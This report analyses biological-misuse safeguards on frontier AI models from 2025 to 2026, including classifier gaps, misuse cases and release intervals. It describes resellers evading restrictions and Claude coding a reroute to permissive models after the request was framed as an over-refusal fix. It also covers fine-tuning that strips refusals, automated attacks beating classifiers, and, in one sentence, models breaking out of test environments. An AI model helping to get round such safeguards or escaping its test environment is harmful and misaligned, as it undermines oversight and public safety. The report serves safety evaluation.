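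The batch tests were running in February 2026, while the contractor gap was open, but the three services they covered did not include the feedback platforms. Extending the tests to those platforms would have been an easy way to find the gap. The tests would need to record whether the classifier had triggered, not just whether Claude had answered, because Claude may refuse a dangerous prompt by itself and make an unprotected platform look protected. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends much the same practice for monitoring systems in general, with a known violation fed to them at regular intervals and the safeguard treated as broken if it does not respond.

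### What people tried to do with Claude

Anthropic's September threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries.

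| Subject of the research | Claude models that Anthropic named | How the classifiers responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering a mosquito-borne virus | None | Blocked the requests that Anthropic first investigated |
| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Opus 5 | Allowed it |
| Venom molecules, for painkillers and other drugs | None | Largely allowed it, by design |
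| Redesigned toxins | None | Largely allowed it, by design |

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Staff investigated and found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. On the contractor platforms, where logging was switched off, the same request would not have been blocked or given investigators a lead.

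The platform's operator returned within days of the account bans and later changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic later saw the virus research continue, with Claude giving editorial help on the results. The classifiers had blocked Claude from helping these researchers with the most sensitive requests, but how much that slowed the research depends on how good the other models were.

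In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 about planning experiments and analysing data. Anthropic had left both models at ASL-2. It argues that its classifiers forced the researcher onto these weaker models, which gave mainly clerical help. That is plausible, and it is how a tiered system should work, but it also shows that each model's tier matters. The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, and the published evidence for leaving Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 was thin.

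The poxvirus case involved a much stronger model, Opus 5. A customer of another reseller used it to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block the request because the work was dual-use and explicitly focused on weakening a virus. Fable 5's broader classifiers, which Opus 5 lacked, might have caught the request, but by August they were diverting biology questions to Opus 5 anyway.

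Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported countries. It sees the cases as evidence that classifiers are not enough, because they cannot reliably work out a specialist's intentions. Its response is to limit its most advanced biological capabilities to users it has verified and to keep enough data to spot misuse.

None of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The timing weakens this as evidence for the newer safeguards, because Anthropic discovered or acted on four of the five cases in May 2026, before Fable 5 came out in June. Only the poxvirus researcher, who used a model released in July, clearly could have tried Fable 5 instead.

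The five cases are also a selection, so they cannot show how common such research is. In a wider search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. These institutions are outside the countries Anthropic serves, so the number also measures how often its regional restrictions fail.

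### Models that leave the developer's servers

External classifiers run on the developer's computers, between the user and the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it privately, so the developer has no requests to inspect and no accounts to ban. The developer could supply a classifier with the download, but users could leave it off. The developer also cannot fix a jailbreak in copies people already have, or recall the model if later research shows that it is more dangerous than anyone thought.

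Theft of a model's weights has the same effect, which is why ASL-3 includes security for them. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, has a similar effect. Since February 2026, Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than all the contractors generated in eleven months. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models trained this way. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology even when the collected answers contained little about the subject, because the model learned to reason better in general. A biology classifier cannot prevent this because it is not designed to block questions about other subjects, such as programming.

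Two kinds of protection are built into a model's weights. One is refusal training, which a skilled user can remove with further training. The other is a lack of hazardous knowledge, because developers kept some material out of the training data. Anthropic left some data out of Claude's training to reduce dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of its open models.

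OpenAI released those models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025, less than three weeks after it began using its new biological monitor on ChatGPT agent. Because no monitor could protect gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. It trained the larger model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with web browsing, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning. The resulting model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with other companies' open models and concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available.

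The gpt-oss test suits an open model far better than counting refusals, because it measures what the model can do after an attacker has removed them. Its weak point is the comparison with o3. AI Lab Watch had already questioned OpenAI's classification of o3, and any mistake in it carried over to gpt-oss. OpenAI could also monitor and ban o3's users, which it can't do with a downloaded model, so an open model of equal ability would pose more risk. And the test could use only the training methods available in 2025, whereas people can keep improving a downloaded model for years.

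In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that other developers can use to classify content under their own safety policies. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss without adding biology or cybersecurity data, and it applied its earlier worst-case estimate to them instead of repeating the attack behind it. This was reasonable because anyone who wanted a dangerous version could already start from the original gpt-oss, so the new models gave an attacker little new.

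Google released the open model family Gemma 3 in March 2025. It tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and found that knowledge to be low. A low score is reassuring about the model as released, but it does not measure how much biology someone could teach the model afterwards.

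## How quickly did new models ship with safeguards in place?

All three developers reported biological safeguards at launch for every model in the table below, even when they had released their previous safeguarded model only nine days earlier. Anthropic released safeguarded models most often, with 16 more in the 536 days after Opus 4, or about one every 34 days. OpenAI's ten launches after ChatGPT agent were about 49 days apart on average.

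In the last column, "reused" means the developer applied its existing safeguards without announcing a change for that model, "adapted" means it changed part of them, and "extended" means it added a layer or covered more kinds of request. A dash marks an interval where at least one date was given only as a month. The table leaves out Haiku 4.5, which had only Anthropic's baseline protections, and several smaller or specialised models.

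| Released | Model | Days since developer's previous model | Biological safeguards at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | First | New |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 | Reused |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 | Reused |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | Reused |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | Reused |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | Reused |
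| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 49 | Reused; selected partners only |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | Reused |
| 28 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | Reused |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 | Extended to most biology and chemistry |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | Reused |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 24 | Reused |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 39 (84 since Fable 5) | Reused from Fable 5 |
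| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | Extended with Fable's wider filters |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | Reused from Opus 5 |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | Reused; new to the Haiku line |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – (69 since Fable 5.1) | Reused |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | First | New |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 21 | Adapted: same monitor, new refusal training |
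| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 97 | Reused |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | Reused |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | – | Reused |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 28 | Reused |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 49 | Reused |
| June 2026 (limited) | GPT-5.6 | – | Extended with an activation classifier |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | Adapted: new refusal training and monitor |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 | Reused from GPT-5.6 |
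| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 56 | Adapted: missing refusals restored before launch |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | First | New |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | In place; changes unclear |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Reused |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | Adapted, without details |
| September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 21 | Adapted, without details |
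| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | – | Covered in its safety report; vetted cyber defenders first |

### What the intervals show

Anthropic's safeguarded models came out an average of 65 days apart up to Opus 4.6 and 23 days apart after it, but its strongest models did not arrive any faster. Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, and Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 followed at intervals of 63, 84 and 69 days. The gaps up to Opus 4.6 had been between 55 and 75 days.

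The short gaps come from the models in between. Anthropic wrote in Sonnet 5's system card that the model did not advance its capability frontier, and described Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. The number of safeguarded models also grew because cheaper models became capable enough to need safeguards. Anthropic could assess these models largely by comparing them with stronger ones, so a short gap before Sonnet 5 is less worrying than the same gap before a new Mythos model would be.

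OpenAI's intervals have no clear trend. The two shortest, 21 and 19 days, both came just after it introduced a new model with substantial work on the safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its launch-day card for GPT-5 that it was activating the High safeguards for the model. The next interval, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, was the longest at 97 days.

Google's record is harder to compare because Google DeepMind revised its safety framework between releases. It dates version 3.0 to 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, so Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash each came out under a different version.

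A model can launch with "reused" safeguards that differ considerably from those of the model before it, because developers can change safeguards between launches. Anthropic replaced its whole classifier design in late 2025 without tying the change to a launch, and it narrowed Fable 5's biology filters between two releases. The table also covers only the developers' main products. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the blocking classifiers were off until April 2026.

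### Building, fitting and refining

A developer may have to wait while it builds a new safeguard, adapts an existing one to a new model, or refines one already in use. Launch dates alone do not show which of these delays occurred.

Public dates give only a rough idea of how long the safeguards took to build. Anthropic described the layered design behind its first classifiers in October 2024 and activated it about seven months later. The best clue for Fable 5's wider biology filters is in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. In expectations dated 22 February 2026, Anthropic planned to extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses if its models became able to help expert teams significantly with far more destructive weapons. Fable 5 launched with such an extension 107 days later. Work on the filters may have started well before February, or only after Mythos Preview made the need obvious.

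Anthropic also introduced a data retention requirement with Fable 5. On 29 March 2026, its staff finished an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards. On 9 June, 72 days later, Anthropic began requiring all traffic on Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and through other companies' clouds. The data helps investigators find attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier checking one conversation could miss.

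The time taken to fit safeguards to a new model is the delay most relevant to inherited safeguards, and it is the least publicly documented. It can't be inferred from the time between releases. Opus 4.7 came nine days after Mythos Preview, but Anthropic could have worked on both models at once for months. Nor did OpenAI necessarily spend all of the 97 days before GPT-5.1 fitting and testing its safeguards.

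GPT-6.2 Astra provides the closest thing to a measurement. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings, including the missing refusals, on 30 October and received updated versions seven days later. OpenAI launched the model 11 days after that. These dates give a rough idea of how long one round of outside testing and correction can take, although OpenAI had other reasons for choosing its launch date. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers needed only a few hours to retrain and evaluate a classifier, so computing is a small part of the delay and finding out what went wrong takes longer.

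Of the three delays, only refining has clear public start and end dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and narrowed the model's biology filters 59 days later, on 7 August. Anthropic wrote that it had rewritten the classifier's rules over "the past several weeks", but did not say how long it took to retrain and check the classifier.

A government order took Fable 5 offline for 19 of those 59 days, so users spent about 40 days with the broadest filters. The delay did not end in August for everyone, because professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work. Programmers had been able to use it since launch, so a single release date does not show how long each profession waited.

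### How long did Mythos Preview wait for its safeguards?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the public, came out 63 days later. Most of the evidence points to cybersecurity as the main reason for the wait.

In April, Anthropic said it had restricted access to the model because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and it chose cyber defenders and infrastructure providers as the first users. When it released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, it said it expected to offer Mythos-class models to all customers within weeks, once it had developed additional cybersecurity safeguards. Biology became prominent only at the June launch, when Anthropic named biology and cybersecurity as sources of substantial risk and introduced new classifiers for both.

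Anthropic has never said how much of the 63 days went to each set of filters, and an exact division may not be possible. If separate teams worked on them at the same time, only the slower team's work delayed the launch. The biology filter may well have taken less time, because Anthropic accepted a very crude one instead of waiting for a precise one. The unfinished biology work therefore mostly affected users after the launch.

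### Which filters did Anthropic pause for in November?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed another delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its "misuse classifiers". Anthropic had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause had delayed some launches.

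The release pause is separate from the six-week delay, though Johnson's article presents it as part of that delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay of at least six weeks applied to training a new model. It was meant to give Anthropic time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted it. The passage on the release pause gives a condition for ending it but no date. Amodei also mentioned a third measure, limiting one model's use inside the company while staff strengthened their monitoring.

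It is unclear which field was the problem, because on Fable 5 the term "misuse classifiers" could cover the filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. There is some reason to suspect biology, since Anthropic had reported in October that automated attacks did better than human bounty hunters against its biological weapons classifiers. But the company released Fable 5.2 three weeks after publishing that result, so it evidently had not been enough on its own to stop a release. Johnson emphasizes hacking more, though partly because some models had broken out of test environments, which is a different problem from misuse by customers.

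The evidence is too weak to count this pause as a biological delay. It is still relevant to inherited safeguards in general, because Anthropic decided that classifiers already in service were not good enough for its next models.

### The delays that governments caused

The US government caused two interruptions in June 2026, and neither measures how long safeguards take to put in place. On 12 June the Commerce Department, citing national security, barred anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days.

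Anthropic began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. The department lifted its restrictions on both models on 30 June, and the models returned the next day. The order concerned who could use the models, which a biological classifier cannot determine. It did not stop Anthropic from launching Sonnet 5 on 30 June.

OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. The model also had OpenAI's new activation classifier, but the request is enough to explain the limit without assuming that OpenAI was holding the model back to test the classifier.

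These interruptions distort the intervals in the table. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 by 84 days, but customers could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of them. The full interval is therefore more than a quarter longer than the time the biology filters were in public use before Anthropic reused them.

### Does reuse make safe releases faster?

A monitor takes months to design, but once it exists, a developer can reuse it with another model at launch. OpenAI released GPT-5 only 21 days after ChatGPT agent and would have struggled to build a new monitor in that time. Without one to reuse, it would have had to delay GPT-5 or release it with less protection.

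Reusing safeguards also makes it easier to be cautious. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and Anthropic applied its existing safeguards to Opus 4.1 without a full new assessment. These decisions were easy because the safeguards were already running. If each precautionary classification had required months of work, both companies would have had a much stronger incentive to argue that their models were below the threshold.

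One objection is that reusing safeguards saves time on building them but not on testing them. A bug bounty that takes weeks to months does not fit into the 23 days that Anthropic has recently averaged between launches. Automated attacks take 48 hours and fit easily, but they are new and test only the attacks that the software can find. A developer can also test several models in parallel, so the gap between launches understates the time available. However, those tests draw on the same specialists and outside testers, and few people can judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous.

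In an example from cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute had only a brief window for its first tests of Fable 5. It had found no universal jailbreak by launch, but Anthropic acknowledged that the institute had made progress towards one. More time might have shown whether that progress led anywhere. Anthropic responded that jailbreaks need to take enough time and resources for it to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. This shifts some of the work from testing to monitoring after launch, which is less reassuring when someone needs a dangerous answer only once than when an attack takes many attempts.

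Frequent releases also make outside review harder. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card* notes that system cards run to more than 200 pages and now appear so often that the review concentrates on what has changed. That approach is sensible, but a reused safeguard is easy to describe as unchanged, so it may get the least attention when reviewers should be checking whether it still works on the new model.

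Amodei himself has made a broader version of the objection. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His argument carries some weight because he heads the company with the shortest intervals, although Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two months later. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them. Ortutay reports that he also proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improved correspondingly.

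The objection is strongest for a new frontier model and for any safeguard that depends on the model's own training or activations, and weaker for a less capable model behind an unchanged external classifier. But even an upgrade to a well-tested model needs some testing, as the refusals missing from an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra showed.

Outside testers could save some time by starting earlier. According to Johnson, Anthropic has embedded SecureBio, METR and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. SecureBio could use that access to test the biology safeguards during training, then repeat only the most important tests on the final version. Anthropic would need to publish the start and end dates of those final tests, along with the release date, for others to check whether this leaves enough time.
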